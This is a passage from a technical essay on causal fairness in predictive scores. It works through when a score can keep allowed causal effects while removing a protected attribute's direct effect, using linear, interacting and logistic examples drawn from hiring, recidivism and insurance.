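With several allowed links, the condition must hold for each of them. If every direct cause other than X is allowed, the slope in Z may not depend on x any more than the slope in W may. The part h can then no longer contain z, and the expected outcome must have the form

m(x, w, z) = g(w, z) + h(x)

The two requirements now fix every slope of the predictor. When the features can take every combination of values in their ranges, the only fair predictors are g(w, z) + c, where c is a constant. Changing c shifts everyone's score by the same amount.

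If the designers mark Z as neither allowed nor disallowed, they can add any function of Z to a fair predictor without breaking either condition, so Z can act as a proxy for X. In the small model with the linear outcome Y = −X + Z + W + U_Y, the fair predictor with both Z and W allowed is W + Z, up to a constant. If only W is allowed and Z is left unmarked, the most accurate fair score is W + Z/2. The average of X at a given Z is Z/2, so this score uses Z to recover part of the direct effect of X that the designers wanted to remove. To prevent this, they have to classify every input.

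Several attributes can also be disallowed at once, as in the recidivism case, where neither age nor race may have a direct influence. The expected risk must then have the form g(w) + h(a, r). Age and race may interact in any way inside h, because the predictor replaces both with constants. Allowed variables may also interact with each other inside g. Only an interaction between an allowed variable and a disallowed one prevents a fair predictor.

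### Gaps in the range of the data

Inferring a sum of two parts from a zero mixed second derivative requires an assumption about which values of X and W can occur together. It is enough that the possible values form a product of intervals, meaning that every value of X in one interval can occur with every value of W in another. Then x can change from any value to any other while w stays fixed, and the slope in w stays the same throughout.

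The slope of risk against prior offences can differ between age groups separated by a gap in the data. Suppose that people between 30 and 50 never have more than five prior offences, while younger and older people sometimes do. Up to five offences, the number has no effect on risk at any age. Beyond five, risk rises smoothly with each further offence for people over 50 but stays flat for people under 30. The slope doesn't vary with age within any of the three groups, so the mixed second derivative of risk with respect to age and offences is zero wherever there are people. Yet a score without age as an input would need two different slopes at eight prior offences, so no fair predictor exists.

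Wakker and Chateauneuf (1993) studied a related problem in economics, that of representing a person's preferences as a sum of separate parts. They showed that such a sum may exist around every point of a connected region without existing for the whole region, unless the region meets further connectedness conditions. For fair predictors, comparing slopes directly avoids this difficulty. At each w and z, the slope ∂m/∂w must be the same for all values of x that occur there, including those on opposite sides of a gap.

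Gaps in the data also affect the construction. If c is an age of 20, scoring an older person with 30 prior offences requires the expected risk of a 20-year-old with 30 prior offences. The data may contain no such person, in which case the score is an extrapolation.

### Hidden shared causes

The condition concerns a conditional expectation, which one can estimate from ordinary data. It doesn't require the background noises to be independent, and Edström and colleagues note that their definition of predictive parity doesn't either. But without independence or a similar assumption, the slope in W may not be the causal effect of W.

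Suppose that X influences W and only W influences the outcome:

W = X + U_W

Y = W + U_Y

The two noises are standard normal with correlation 0.5, and both are independent of X. In the recidivism case, heavy policing of a neighbourhood could produce such a correlation by raising both the number of recorded offences and the chance of another arrest. The expected outcome is then

E[Y | X = x, W = w] = w + (w − x)/2 = 1.5w − 0.5x

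The second derivative is zero, so the theorem gives a predictor equal to 1.5W plus a constant. This predictor satisfies predictive parity when parity is defined in terms of slopes. But raising a person's W by one unit would raise the score by 1.5 and the outcome by only 1. The formula also includes a direct effect of −0.5 for X, although X has no direct effect.

A hidden cause can make the condition fail even when the outcome contains no interaction. If the noise in W had a standard deviation of 2 for some values of X and 1 for others, the slope in W would be 1.25 where the standard deviation is 2 and 1.5 where it is 1. No score that uses only W could match both slopes, even though one more unit of W adds exactly one unit to everyone's outcome.

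## Why do linear models allow both, and what inequality remains?

In a linear model, one more unit of a variable changes the outcome by the same amount regardless of the other variables' values. A designer can therefore remove the protected attribute's term without changing the effects of the allowed variables. The groups' average scores can still differ, sometimes by more than their real outcomes do.

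Suppose the expected outcome is

m(x, w, z) = β₀ + αx + βw + γz

The slope in w is β and the slope in z is γ. Both are constants, so every mixed second derivative is zero, and the theorem of Edström and colleagues guarantees a fair predictor. To get it, one deletes αx, or puts a constant in its place, and keeps the other coefficients. For the small model's linear outcome, Y = −X + Z + W + U_Y, this gives

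Ŷ = Z + W

Only the outcome equation has to be linear. X can influence W in any way, because the predictor uses the values of W as given. The outcome equation must be linear in the variables themselves. A regression with a product term such as X·W doesn't meet this condition, even though statisticians also call it linear, because its slope in W changes with X.

### Deleting the term or refitting without it

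As in the hiring model, refitting without the protected attribute gives a different score. Least squares on Z and W alone chooses the coefficients b_Z and b_W that make the error uncorrelated with both variables:

2b_Z + b_W = 2

b_Z + 3b_W = 2

The numbers on the left are the variances and the covariance of Z and W. Those on the right are the covariances of Y with Z (−1 + 2 + 1) and with W (−2 + 1 + 3). The solution is

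Ŷ = 0.8Z + 0.4W

The coefficients are no longer 1 because Z and W now partly act as proxies for X. The best estimate of X from Z and W is 0.2Z + 0.6W. Each unit of X lowers the outcome by one, so the regression subtracts this estimate from Z + W. X has no direct influence on the refitted score, but the score fails predictive parity along both allowed links.

The refitted score is also more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.6 beyond the unavoidable noise, compared with 2 for Z + W. An algorithm trained for accuracy without using X will therefore move towards the refitted score.

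Edström and colleagues saw this happen in neural networks that they tuned on simulated data from the small model, penalising the direct influence of X but not mismatched slopes. The average slopes in Z and W each fell from around 1 to around 0.5. These are measurements on trained networks, whereas 0.8 and 0.4 are the exact least-squares values for the whole population. The exact values would also minimise the networks' training objective if the influence of X were held at zero. Tuning lasted only 20 passes over 1,000 simulated people, so the networks may have stopped before reaching those values.

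In general, refitting adds to each allowed coefficient the direct effect α times that variable's coefficient in a regression of X on the allowed variables. With W as the only allowed variable, its coefficient changes by

α · Cov(X, W) / Var(W)

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if X has no direct effect or is uncorrelated with W.

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives an invented example in which monthly pay is 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. In a sample of ten people, a regression of pay on education alone gives 602 plus 128 per year. The immigrants in the sample average 4 years of education and the natives 6.6, so low education acts as a proxy for being an immigrant. Natives earn 760 more on average. Deleting the ethnicity term from the full regression reduces this gap to 260, the part that comes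 from education. The regression on education alone leaves a gap of about 333.

A constant must replace the deleted term, and the data don't determine which one. Choosing zero assumes that the natives' pay was right and the immigrants' was too low, while choosing −500 assumes that the immigrants' pay was right and the natives got a bonus. Žliobaitė suggests using the population average, which is −250 here.

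Refitting can even bring in a variable that has no effect on the outcome. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2019) gives the example of clerks who set interest rates on loans by salary and race. They ignore the applicant's postcode, but it is correlated with race. A regression without race therefore gives the postcode a nonzero coefficient, and the model charges people more for living in certain neighbourhoods. If the regression includes race, the postcode's coefficient is zero and stays zero when the race term is later deleted.

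The same paper gives a reason not to worry about the larger error of a score like Z + W. Suppose that past decisions were fair decisions plus an amount that depended only on race. With enough data and a correctly specified model, one can fit the decisions with race as an input, average the predictions over race, and recover the fair decisions up to a constant, even if the training data contain no fair decisions. The larger error on past outcomes then measures the discrimination that the designers wanted to remove. This defence fails if the direct effect of race had a legitimate source that nobody recorded.

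Pope and Sydnor proposed an earlier method for removing proxy effects without banning the correlated variables in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). Their method applies to models that set prices or eligibility, where the use of postcodes and credit scores is contentious.

Auditors can also compare the two fits to test for proxies. Under the approach in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), an insurer fits its model with and without the protected attribute and treats shifts in the coefficients as evidence that variables act as proxies. In the small model, adding X would change the coefficient of Z from 0.8 to 1 and that of W from 0.4 to 1. The paper interprets the rules of New York's insurance regulator as compatible with such a test, and says the Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to investigate whether credit-based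 insurance scores stand in for race and neighbourhood income. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) presents an algorithm that detects proxies in a linear regression and can exempt one variable whose use is justified.

Deleting the term requires data on the protected attribute during training, although the finished score doesn't use it. Žliobaitė argues that a law against collecting such data would therefore make it hard to guarantee non-discrimination. She reports that lawyers nevertheless wanted the attribute removed.

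### How removing an effect can widen the gap

The direct, indirect and spurious effects add up to 1.5 per unit of X for the fair predictor Z + W, but to 0.5 for the real outcome. Removing the disallowed effect triples the gap between people with different values of X.

| Score | Direct | Through W | Spurious | Gap per unit of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecast, −X + Z + W | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
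| Term deleted, Z + W | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Refitted, 0.8Z + 0.4W | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the real outcome, the direct effect of −1 offsets two thirds of the 1.5 that comes through W and through the cause shared with Z. Predictive parity requires the score to keep the effects of W and Z, so removing the direct effect leaves the full 1.5. An employer creates the same kind of offset by giving extra points to applicants from a group with less access to education. If the designers of a hiring score disallow the direct path, they remove the extra points, and the score reflects the full difference in education.

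In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) calculate that removing the direct effect from a linear model with one mediator and no shared causes subtracts exactly that effect from the gap. They apply the same rule to non-linear models, provided the indirect and spurious effects on the score remain equal to those on the outcome.

Whether removing the direct effect widens or narrows the gap depends on the signs and sizes of the effects. In the salary example, ethnicity and education both favour natives, so the gap narrows. It widens if the direct effect is opposite in sign to the sum of the retained effects and less than twice as large. In the small model, if the direct effect were −3, removing it would change the gap from −1.5 to +1.5, reversing its direction but not changing its size. If the direct effect were more negative than that, removing it would narrow the gap.

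Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, make the offset a separate term. They measure inequality in means by the variance of the group averages, which for a linear score is the variance due to the direct effect, plus the variance due to the other variables, plus twice the covariance of the two. Applied to the best forecast in the small model, this gives

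2 + 4.5 − 6 = 0.5

Deleting the direct effect removes both the 2 and the covariance term of −6, which leaves 4.5. The paper calls the covariance term an interaction, although the model contains no product of variables.

### When a fair predictor also has equal averages

A fair predictor satisfies the mean version of population parity only if the allowed and spurious contributions that it retains add up to zero. In a linear model with every input other than X allowed, the sum is

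β · Cov(W, X)/Var(X) + γ · Cov(Z, X)/Var(X)

with one such term for each allowed variable. Predictive parity fixes β and γ, and the covariances are facts about the population. The designers can choose only the constant, which doesn't affect the gap.

One can check the condition without adding up the retained effects. The gap in the real outcome is the disallowed effect plus the retained effects, so the retained effects sum to zero exactly when the disallowed effect equals the whole gap. In the salary example, the disallowed effect is 500 and the gap is 760, so the retained effects sum to 260. If the groups' real outcomes have equal averages, a fair predictor must give the groups unequal average predictions whenever the disallowed effect isn't zero.

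Designers who want equal averages anyway have to give up one of the path conditions. Suppose they keep the coefficients of Z and W at 1. Then only the coefficient of X is left to adjust, and the gap closes at

Ŷ = Z + W − 1.5X

This is the most accurate score that is independent of X. Its direct effect is −1.5, which is 50% larger in magnitude than the one the designers objected to.

They could instead leave Z unmarked and choose its coefficient freely. The score W − 2Z, which is −2 times the earlier score Z − W/2, then satisfies both path conditions and population parity. But this score falls as Z rises, even though the outcome rises. The score's mean squared error, excluding noise, is 14, compared with 3 for a score that gives everyone the same number.

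The retained sum is zero without any adjustment if all the allowed variables are uncorrelated with the protected attribute. Chzhen and Schreuder made the stronger assumption of independence in a 2022 paper on fair linear regression. Their method averages out the term for group membership, which is equivalent to deleting it and adding a constant. Tierny and colleagues compared this method with refitting on real data. They measured inequality as the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of two groups scoring below it. For law students' grades, with race as the attribute, the difference was 0.43 for the full regression, 0.13 for the refitted one and 0.08 for the averaged one. For violent crime in 1,994 US communities, with an attribute based on the Black share of the population, the figures were 0.61, 0.55 and 0.54. Most of the inequality in the law data came from the race term,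 while nearly all of it in the crime data came through the other variables.

Insurers face the same problem. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) constructs an example in which an uncontroversially non-discriminatory price fails the three most popular group fairness criteria, including statistical parity. The paper calls this puzzling, but the failure of statistical parity is to be expected from the sum above, because a price based on legitimate risk factors will usually differ between groups if the risk factors do.

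Equal averages guarantee full population parity in the small model, but in other models one group's scores may be more spread out than another's. Suppose a fair score is normally distributed with mean 0 in two groups, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 1 in the second. A cut-off at 2 then selects 16% of the first group and 2% of the second. Tierny and colleagues correct this by rescaling the scores within each group. After rescaling, one more unit of an allowed variable adds more points in one group than in the other, so the score violates both path conditions.

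## How do interactions between variables make the two requirements conflict?

The two requirements conflict when a disallowed variable changes the effect of an allowed one. A score can then reproduce the allowed effect only if it depends on the disallowed variable, which the designers wanted to prevent.

The small model's second outcome has this property:

Y = X·Z·W + U_Y

Suppose two people both have z = 1, but one has x = 1 and the other has x = −1. The expected outcome has slope xz in W, so one more unit of W raises the first person's expected outcome by 1 and lowers the second person's by 1. Statistical parity along the direct link means that the score can't vary with x, so its slope in W must be the same for both people. Predictive parity requires that slope to be 1 for the first person and −1 for the second. No function can meet both requirements, so neither more data nor a larger network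 would help.

Here, the mixed second derivative in Edström and colleagues' theorem is z, which is zero only for people with Z = 0. The slope in Z is xw, which leads to the same conflict.

### Two scores that leave out X

Designers who insist on removing the direct influence of X still have to choose some score. In the linear model, they could fix X at its mean and keep everything else. Here the mean of X is zero, so the same method gives

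Ŷ = 0·Z·W = 0

for everybody. Its mean squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is the average of X²Z²W². For normal variables with mean zero, one finds such an average by pairing up the six factors in all 15 possible ways, multiplying the covariances of the pairs and adding the results. With V for variances and C for covariances, this gives

V_X·V_Z·V_W + 2(V_X·C_ZW² + V_Z·C_XW² + V_W·C_XZ²) + 8·C_XZ·C_XW·C_ZW

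= 12 + 26 + 16 = 54

In the linear model, the same step caused an error of only 2 and left the effects of Z and W intact, but here it removes them along with the effect of X.

Fixing X at another value c gives the score c·Z·W, with an error of 54 + 8c². The score's slope in W is c·Z, which is correct only for people with X = c. The choice of c changes the slopes, unlike in the linear model.

The other option is to refit without X. The most accurate score that uses only Z and W replaces X with its best estimate from them, which is 0.2Z + 0.6W, as in the linear model:

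Ŷ = Z·W·(0.2Z + 0.6W)

The variance of X around this estimate is 2 − 0.2·1 − 0.6·2 = 0.6, and the average of Z²W² is 2·3 + 2·1² = 8. The error is therefore 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. The refitted score does not use X, but it accounts for 91% of the variation that the best forecast explains.

| Score | Error beyond noise | Slope in W | Slope in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecast, X·Z·W | 0 | XZ | XW |
| X fixed at 0 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
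| Refitted | 4.8 | 0.2Z² + 1.2ZW | 0.4ZW + 0.6W² |

The refitted score relies on proxies for its accuracy, and they distort its slopes. Among people with z = 1 and w = 1, the average of X is 0.8, so one more unit of W adds 0.8 on average, but the score's slope in W at that point is 1.4. The slope is 0.6 too high because a higher W also raises the estimate of X.

Even so, the refitted score comes closer to predictive parity than the constant score. The mean squared difference from the real slope in W is about 4.1 for the refitted score and 6 for the constant one, and for the slope in Z it is about 2.1 and 14, respectively. This reverses the result for the linear model, where fixing X reproduced both slopes exactly and refitting distorted them. The neural networks of Edström and colleagues also predicted this outcome poorly when X was fixed at its mean.

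The constant score's only advantage is that it contains no information about X. Any useful score here that leaves out X must rely on proxies for it, so a designer who objects to proxies must accept a useless score.

### Curved effects without a conflict

The product outcome is non-linear, but non-linearity by itself does no harm. Consider

Y = X² + exp(W) + Z·W + U_Y

with the direct link from X disallowed and the links from W and Z allowed. The slope in W is exp(w) + z and the slope in Z is w. Neither contains x, so the score

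Ŷ = exp(W) + Z·W + c

meets both requirements. The product Z·W is an interaction, but both of its variables are allowed and the score can simply copy it.

The best constant c is 2, the average of X², which leaves an error of 8. Fixing X at its mean would instead give c = 0, the square of the average, which would lower everyone's score by 2 and raise the error to 12. Both scores are fair, but designers who care about the general level of the scores should average the forecast over X rather than plug in the average X.

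What matters is whether the function is additive in the protected attribute. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, call a function additive in a variable if it is the sum of one part that depends only on that variable and another that doesn't depend on it. The parts can have any shape. To test their method for finding interactions, they constructed an artificial outcome that includes the terms

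2 sin²(πx₆) − 0.8 exp(−2(x₄ − x₅))

Although the sine term rises and falls, x₆ could be a protected attribute without causing conflict because no other variable shares its term. The exponential term is the product −0.8·exp(−2x₄)·exp(2x₅), so no fair predictor would exist if x₄ were disallowed and x₅ allowed. The method detected interactions for x₄ and x₅ but none for x₆.

Conversely, an outcome can be almost linear and still have no fair predictor. Adding 0.1·X·W to the linear outcome makes the slope in W equal to 1 + 0.1x, which is between 0.72 and 1.28 for about 95% of people. A score with a slope of 1 therefore violates predictive parity for nearly everyone, but only slightly. The theorem establishes whether a fair predictor exists, but not how large the violation has to be when there is none.

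A single binary variable cannot have a curved effect, because two points always lie on a straight line. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses this fact to show that two binary variables have a non-additive interaction if the effect of one changes with the value of the other. If race and the degree of the charge are both binary in the data, any departure from a linear model of the two is therefore an interaction between them.

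### Finding interactions in a fitted model

In practice, designers don't know the true equation and have to look for interactions in a fitted forecast. Friedman and Popescu compare the forecast with the sum of two averaged versions of it, one that depends only on the variable in question and one that depends on all the others. Their statistic is the squared difference as a share of the forecast's total variation. For X, it is 44/54, or 0.81, with the product outcome and zero with the curved outcome above. Their separate statistic for a pair of variables is undefined for X and W in the product outcome, because it divides by the variation left after averaging the forecast over Z, which is zero when Z has a mean of zero.

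The test can also give false alarms. When inputs are highly correlated, a model can represent a curved effect of one variable as an interaction between several. In the small model, X and W have a correlation of 0.82, so a flexible algorithm could partly replace X² with X·W and lose little accuracy. An auditor would then see a conflict that doesn't exist in the real outcome. To guard against this, Friedman and Popescu generate artificial data from a model without interactions, fit the same algorithm to them and see how large the statistic becomes by chance.

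Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, uses a narrower concept. He says that the direct and indirect effects of X interact only if X also influences W. One of his examples is

Y = X + W + X·W

where X and W are independent coin flips. There is no indirect effect for the direct one to interact with. But W adds 1 to the outcome when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, so the condition of Edström and colleagues fails and no fair predictor exists. Their requirement applies to the link W → Y, whether or not X has any influence on W. Plečko tested for five kinds of interaction between effects in each of ten public datasets, and 10 of the 50 tests were significant at the 5% level. After correction for the number of tests, three remained. These counts don't show how often the theorem's condition holds, because his tests can miss an interaction between variables when no effects interact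 or when opposite interactions cancel.

### The same model on two scales

With a yes-or-no outcome, the answer also depends on the units in which one measures an effect. The expected outcome is then a probability p, so the theorem requires an allowed variable to add the same number of percentage points at every value of the protected attribute. A logistic model, a standard choice for such outcomes, instead adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Take the model

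log(p/(1 − p)) = x + w

where x and w are each 0 or 1.

| | p when w = 0 | p when w = 1 | Added to p | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.150 | 1 |

On the log-odds scale, the score w + c meets both requirements. On the probability scale no score does, because a score that does not use x would have to add two different amounts, 0.231 and 0.150. The results differ between the scales only because of predictive parity. Statistical parity along the direct link holds on both scales for any score that does not use x.

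Researchers who test two treatments in the same trial face the same ambiguity. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* lists a formula for interaction on each of three scales. Applied to the table, the formula for differences gives −0.081, where 0 would mean no interaction. The formulas for ratios of probabilities and ratios of odds give 0.82 and 1 respectively, where 1 means no interaction.

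The severity of the conflict depends on the range of the model's probabilities. In a logistic model, if w is continuous with coefficient β, the slope of the probability p with respect to w is β·p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25β at a probability of 50%, 0.21β at 30% or 70%, and 0.09β at 10% or 90%. It changes little between 30% and 70%, so a logistic model whose probabilities all lie in that range behaves much like a linear one.

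The conflict can also disappear by coincidence. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds in the example changes the four probabilities to 27%, 50%, 50% and 73%. w then adds 23 percentage points whatever the value of x, and a fair score exists on both scales.

No such coincidence is possible between differences and ratios. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two variables both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. To see why, write p₁₀ for the probability when x = 1 and w = 0, and so on. Additive effects require p₁₁ = p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀, and multiplicative effects require p₁₁ = p₁₀·p₀₁/p₀₀. The two right-hand sides differ by

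(p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀)/p₀₀

which is zero only if one of the variables has no effect when the other is 0. If x has no such effect, the designers have nothing to remove there, and if w has none, they have nothing to keep.

In the hiring model, for example, a doctorate raises the chance of being hired by 50 percentage points for both women and men, but it multiplies a woman's chance by 6 (from 10% to 60%) and a man's by about 4.3 (from 15% to 65%). Designers who want to preserve these proportional effects cannot do so with a score that doesn't use gender.

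Plečko defines the absence of interaction separately for differences in probability, log-probabilities and log-odds. Edström and colleagues define predictive parity by the expected outcome, which is a probability when the outcome is binary. But when they apply their method to the COMPAS data, they tune the log-odds, because the final yes-or-no prediction has no usable slope. A score that meets both requirements on the log-odds scale will generally not satisfy their definition, which uses probabilities.

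Changing the scale doesn't help for the product outcome X·Z·W, because any increasing transformation preserves the direction of an effect, and the effect of W on the expected outcome has opposite directions at x = 1 and x = −1. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) call such reversals qualitative or "crossover" interactions in *A Tutorial on Interaction*. If X, Z and W could take only positive values, there would be no reversal. The logarithm of the expected outcome would then be log X + log Z + log W, and Z·W times any positive constant would be a fair score on the logarithmic scale.

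### Thresholds and prices

Which scale matters depends on what the designers do with the score. If they select a fixed number of people, only the order of the scores matters. Increasing transformations preserve that order, so the designers can use whichever scale makes the effects additive. In the logistic example, w + c ranks people with w = 1 above people with w = 0, which matches the order of the real probabilities within each group. With the product outcome, an additive score cannot match even the order within each group, because when z = 1, a higher W should raise a person's rank if x = 1 and lower it if x = −1.

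A fixed cut-off is different because the constant c affects who passes it. Suppose a court detains everyone whose predicted risk is at least 70%. With c = 0, the logistic score gives a risk of 50% when w = 0 and 73% when w = 1, so the court detains only people with w = 1. With c = 1, the risks rise to 73% and 88%, so the court detains everyone. Both scores are fair on the log-odds scale, but w affects who is detained only when c = 0. The designers therefore have to justify their choice of c, for example by requiring the average predicted risk to equal the actual rate.

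The probability scale is usually the relevant one for prices, because expected costs are proportional to probabilities. Suppose an insurer pays 10,000 dollars if the event happens and charges the expected cost. Moving from w = 0 to w = 1 adds about 2,311 dollars to the expected cost of insuring somebody with x = 0, and about 1,497 dollars for somebody with x = 1. A price based on the log-odds score with c = 0 adds 2,311 dollars for everybody. The increase for people with x = 1 would therefore be about 800 dollars more than the increase in the insurer's expected cost, even though the score is fair on the log-odds scale.

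Epidemiologists have debated the same choice for decades. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quote the 2007 STROBE guidelines for reporting observational studies, which describe a consensus that absolute risks suit public health and clinical decisions better than relative risks. The same reasoning applies when a court wants to know how many crimes a detention policy would prevent, because that number depends on differences in probability. But a court can use the log-odds if it only needs to decide which 100 of 1,000 defendants to supervise most closely.

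## Why does one theorem promise a predictor that another rules out?

The two theorems set different requirements. Plečko and Bareinboim's theorem restricts a few averages over the population, and some score always meets those requirements. Edström and colleagues' theorem restricts slopes at every combination of features, which no score can satisfy if an allowed variable interacts with a disallowed one.

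### What Theorem 2 proves

Plečko and Bareinboim write that one can construct a score meeting their requirements for any choice of allowed effects, and they refer to an appendix for the proof. Theorem 2, in that appendix, covers only the case in which the direct, indirect and spurious effects are all allowed. The score is a function f(X, Z, W), where W stands for the mediators and Z for background features that X doesn't influence. It has the smallest mean squared error among the functions whose three effects equal those of the outcome. The proof shows that the formulas used to calculate the effects from data give the true causal effects on the score because a score computed from X, Z and W fits into the same causal diagram as the outcome.

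The constraints do not change the result in this case. The best forecast m(x, w, z) already has the same three effects as the outcome, and no other function has a smaller error, so the minimisation returns m.

For the other cases, the appendix gives only a sketch of an argument. If the indirect effect is disallowed, one replaces its constraint with the requirement that the effect be zero, which the minimisation is then supposed to guarantee. But the minimisation can guarantee this only if at least one function satisfies all the constraints, and the appendix gives no argument that such a function exists.

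Such a function does exist for every choice, provided that people with the same background and mediators occur in both groups. Call the groups x₀ and x₁. The formulas for the indirect and spurious effects use only f(x₁, w, z), the scores that people would get as members of x₁. One can therefore choose these scores to get both effects right, and then choose f(x₀, w, z) to get the direct effect right. If the direct effect is disallowed, the following scores work for everybody:

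| Effects to keep | Score |
|---|---|
| Indirect and spurious | m(x₁, w, z) |
| Spurious only | E[Y given X = x₁, Z = z] |
| Indirect only | m(x₁, w, z) − E[Y given X = x₁, Z = z] |
| Neither | any constant |

The second score averages over the mediators, so it can't have an indirect effect. The third subtracts that average from the forecast. The remainder averages zero in group x₁ at every value of z, so it has no spurious effect. If the designers also want to keep the direct effect, they subtract its size from the score of everyone in x₀. These constructions cover all eight choices, and the claim is correct for averages, although the appendix doesn't prove it.

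The score m(x₁, w, z) is constructed in the same way as the fair predictor in Edström and colleagues' theorem. With averages, this construction works even when the theorem's condition fails.

### One outcome with two answers

Let X be 0 or 1, and let

W = X + U_W

Y = X + W + X·W

where U_W is independent noise with an average of zero. W then averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other. The direct link X → Y is disallowed and the link W → Y is allowed.

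One more unit of W raises the outcome by 1 in group 0 and by 2 in group 1. A score that ignores X has the same slope in both groups, so by the pointwise theorem no fair predictor exists. To see what happens to the averages, set X separately on the two causal paths and write down the average outcome:

| | W as it would be under X = 0 | W as it would be under X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 on the direct path | 0 | 1 |
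| X = 1 on the direct path | 1 | 3 |

The gap between the groups is 3, the difference between the bottom right and top left entries. X and W share no causes, so none of the gap is spurious. Changing X on the direct path alone adds 1, and so does changing W alone. The remaining 1 is an interaction term, which appears only when both change.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie in which the total effect consists only of this term. A drug activates a protein, and the two attack a disease together. The drug's direct effect is zero because the drug is useless without the protein, and its indirect effect is zero because the protein is useless without the drug, yet the drug works. The paper notes that the total effect is the sum of a direct and an indirect part in linear models but not in general.

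### Effects with opposite transitions

The causal explanation formula nevertheless splits the total effect into a direct and an indirect part with nothing left over. In the example, it first changes X on the direct path, which takes the average from 0 to 1 down the left column, so the direct part is 1. It then changes W, which takes the average from 1 to 3 along the bottom row. This gives an indirect part of 2, which includes the interaction.

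This is also why the formula has minus signs. It needs the step along the bottom row, not the step of 1 along the top row, which starts from the same baseline as the direct effect. The effect of the opposite transition, from W under X = 1 to W under X = 0, is 1 − 3 = −2, and subtracting it gives the bottom-row step of 2.

Plečko reports that critics often see these opposite transitions as a shortcoming, and he credits VanderWeele's 2015 work with showing that they arise from interactions. Without an interaction, the steps in the top and bottom rows would be the same size, and reversing the transition would change only the sign.

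His own version keeps the same direction throughout and adds the interactions as separate terms:

gap = direct + indirect + direct-indirect interaction + spurious + causal-spurious interaction

The direct, indirect and spurious effects all describe a change from x₀ to x₁. The direct-indirect interaction is

{E[Y(x₁, W(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, W(x₁))]} − {E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, W(x₀))]}

with all four averages taken over the members of x₀. In words, it is the change in the direct effect when the mediators move from their values under x₀ to their values under x₁. One can rearrange the four averages so that the same number becomes the change in the indirect effect when X changes on the direct path. For the example, the formula gives 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.

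The causal-spurious interaction is the difference between the total effect of X among members of one group and its total effect among members of the other. In Plečko's example, the outcome is Y = X + Z + X·Z, where Z is a binary background feature. If Z is 1 for 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, X raises the outcome by 1 + Z, which averages 1.4 in group 0 and 1.6 in group 1. The gap in average outcome between the groups is 1.8, which is the sum of a direct effect of 1.4, a spurious effect of 0.2 and an interaction of 0.2. If Z were equally common in both groups, the spurious effect and the interaction would both be zero, even though the product X·Z would still be in the equation. A longer version of the decomposition has seven terms because it separates the interactions of the spurious effect with the direct effect, with the indirect effect and with both together.

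Papers on causal fairness still mostly use the older form, including *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* for generated text and *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) for data tables. In the Adult census data, the second paper finds a gap of about 19 percentage points between women's and men's rates of low income, and attributes about 16 of those points to the direct effect. Any interaction is in the other 3 points, where a reader can't separate it from the indirect and spurious effects.

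Leaving the interaction out altogether also causes a problem. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) warns that effects measured separately from a common baseline contain no interaction terms, so one can't simply add them to get the total effect. In the example, the separate effects would add up to 2 of the 3 points.

### Matching one average or both

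The effect through W is 1 when X is held at 0 on the direct path and 2 when X is held at 1. A score that ignores X has the same effect through W in both cases, so a designer can match 1 with the score W or 2 with the score 2W, but can't match both with one score.

Plečko and Bareinboim require only one of them. Their indirect effect holds X at x₁ on the direct path, so a score of 2W passes if group 1 is labeled x₁. If an auditor swaps the labels, X is held at 0 and the score has to be W. In the drug example, the choice of label determines whether the score keeps all of the drug's effect, as influence through the protein, or none of it.

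The averages also don't determine how the score varies with W. If the noise U_W has a variance of 1, W² averages 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, so 2W² also has the required effect of 2. But 2W² falls as W rises towards zero, while the outcome rises with W everywhere. The parity requirement allows this score, though minimising the error would normally rule it out.

Now suppose that the designers want to match both effects through W. In general, let I₀ be the outcome's average effect through W with X held at x₀ on the direct path, and let I₁ be the same effect with X held at x₁. The direct-indirect interaction is then I₁ − I₀. A score f(w, z) that ignores X has a single effect through W,

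E[f(W(x₁), Z)] − E[f(W(x₀), Z)]

To match both values, this number must equal both I₀ and I₁, so the interaction must be zero. Conversely, if the interaction is zero, the score m(x₁, w, z) has an effect of I₁, which equals I₀. So when X shifts W, a score without X can match both values if and only if the average direct-indirect interaction is zero.

The same rule holds for scores that use X, as long as their average direct effect is zero whether the mediators take the values they would have under x₀ or under x₁. The score's own direct-indirect interaction is the difference between these two direct effects, so it is also zero, and the score again has only one effect through W.

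### What the smallest error does to individuals

Theorem 2 lets the score use X, and Plečko and Bareinboim's requirements constrain the direct effect only with the mediators as they would be under x₀. A score can therefore meet the direct-effect requirement and still depend directly on X when the mediators take other values, which a designer might not expect.

Change the hiring model so that a doctorate adds 50 percentage points to a woman's chance of being hired and 60 to a man's. Women then have a chance of 10% without a doctorate and 60% with one, and men have 15% and 75%. As before, 50% of women and 70% of men hold a doctorate. Taking women as x₀, the averages are:

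| | Doctorates as common as among women | Doctorates as common as among men |
|---|---|---|
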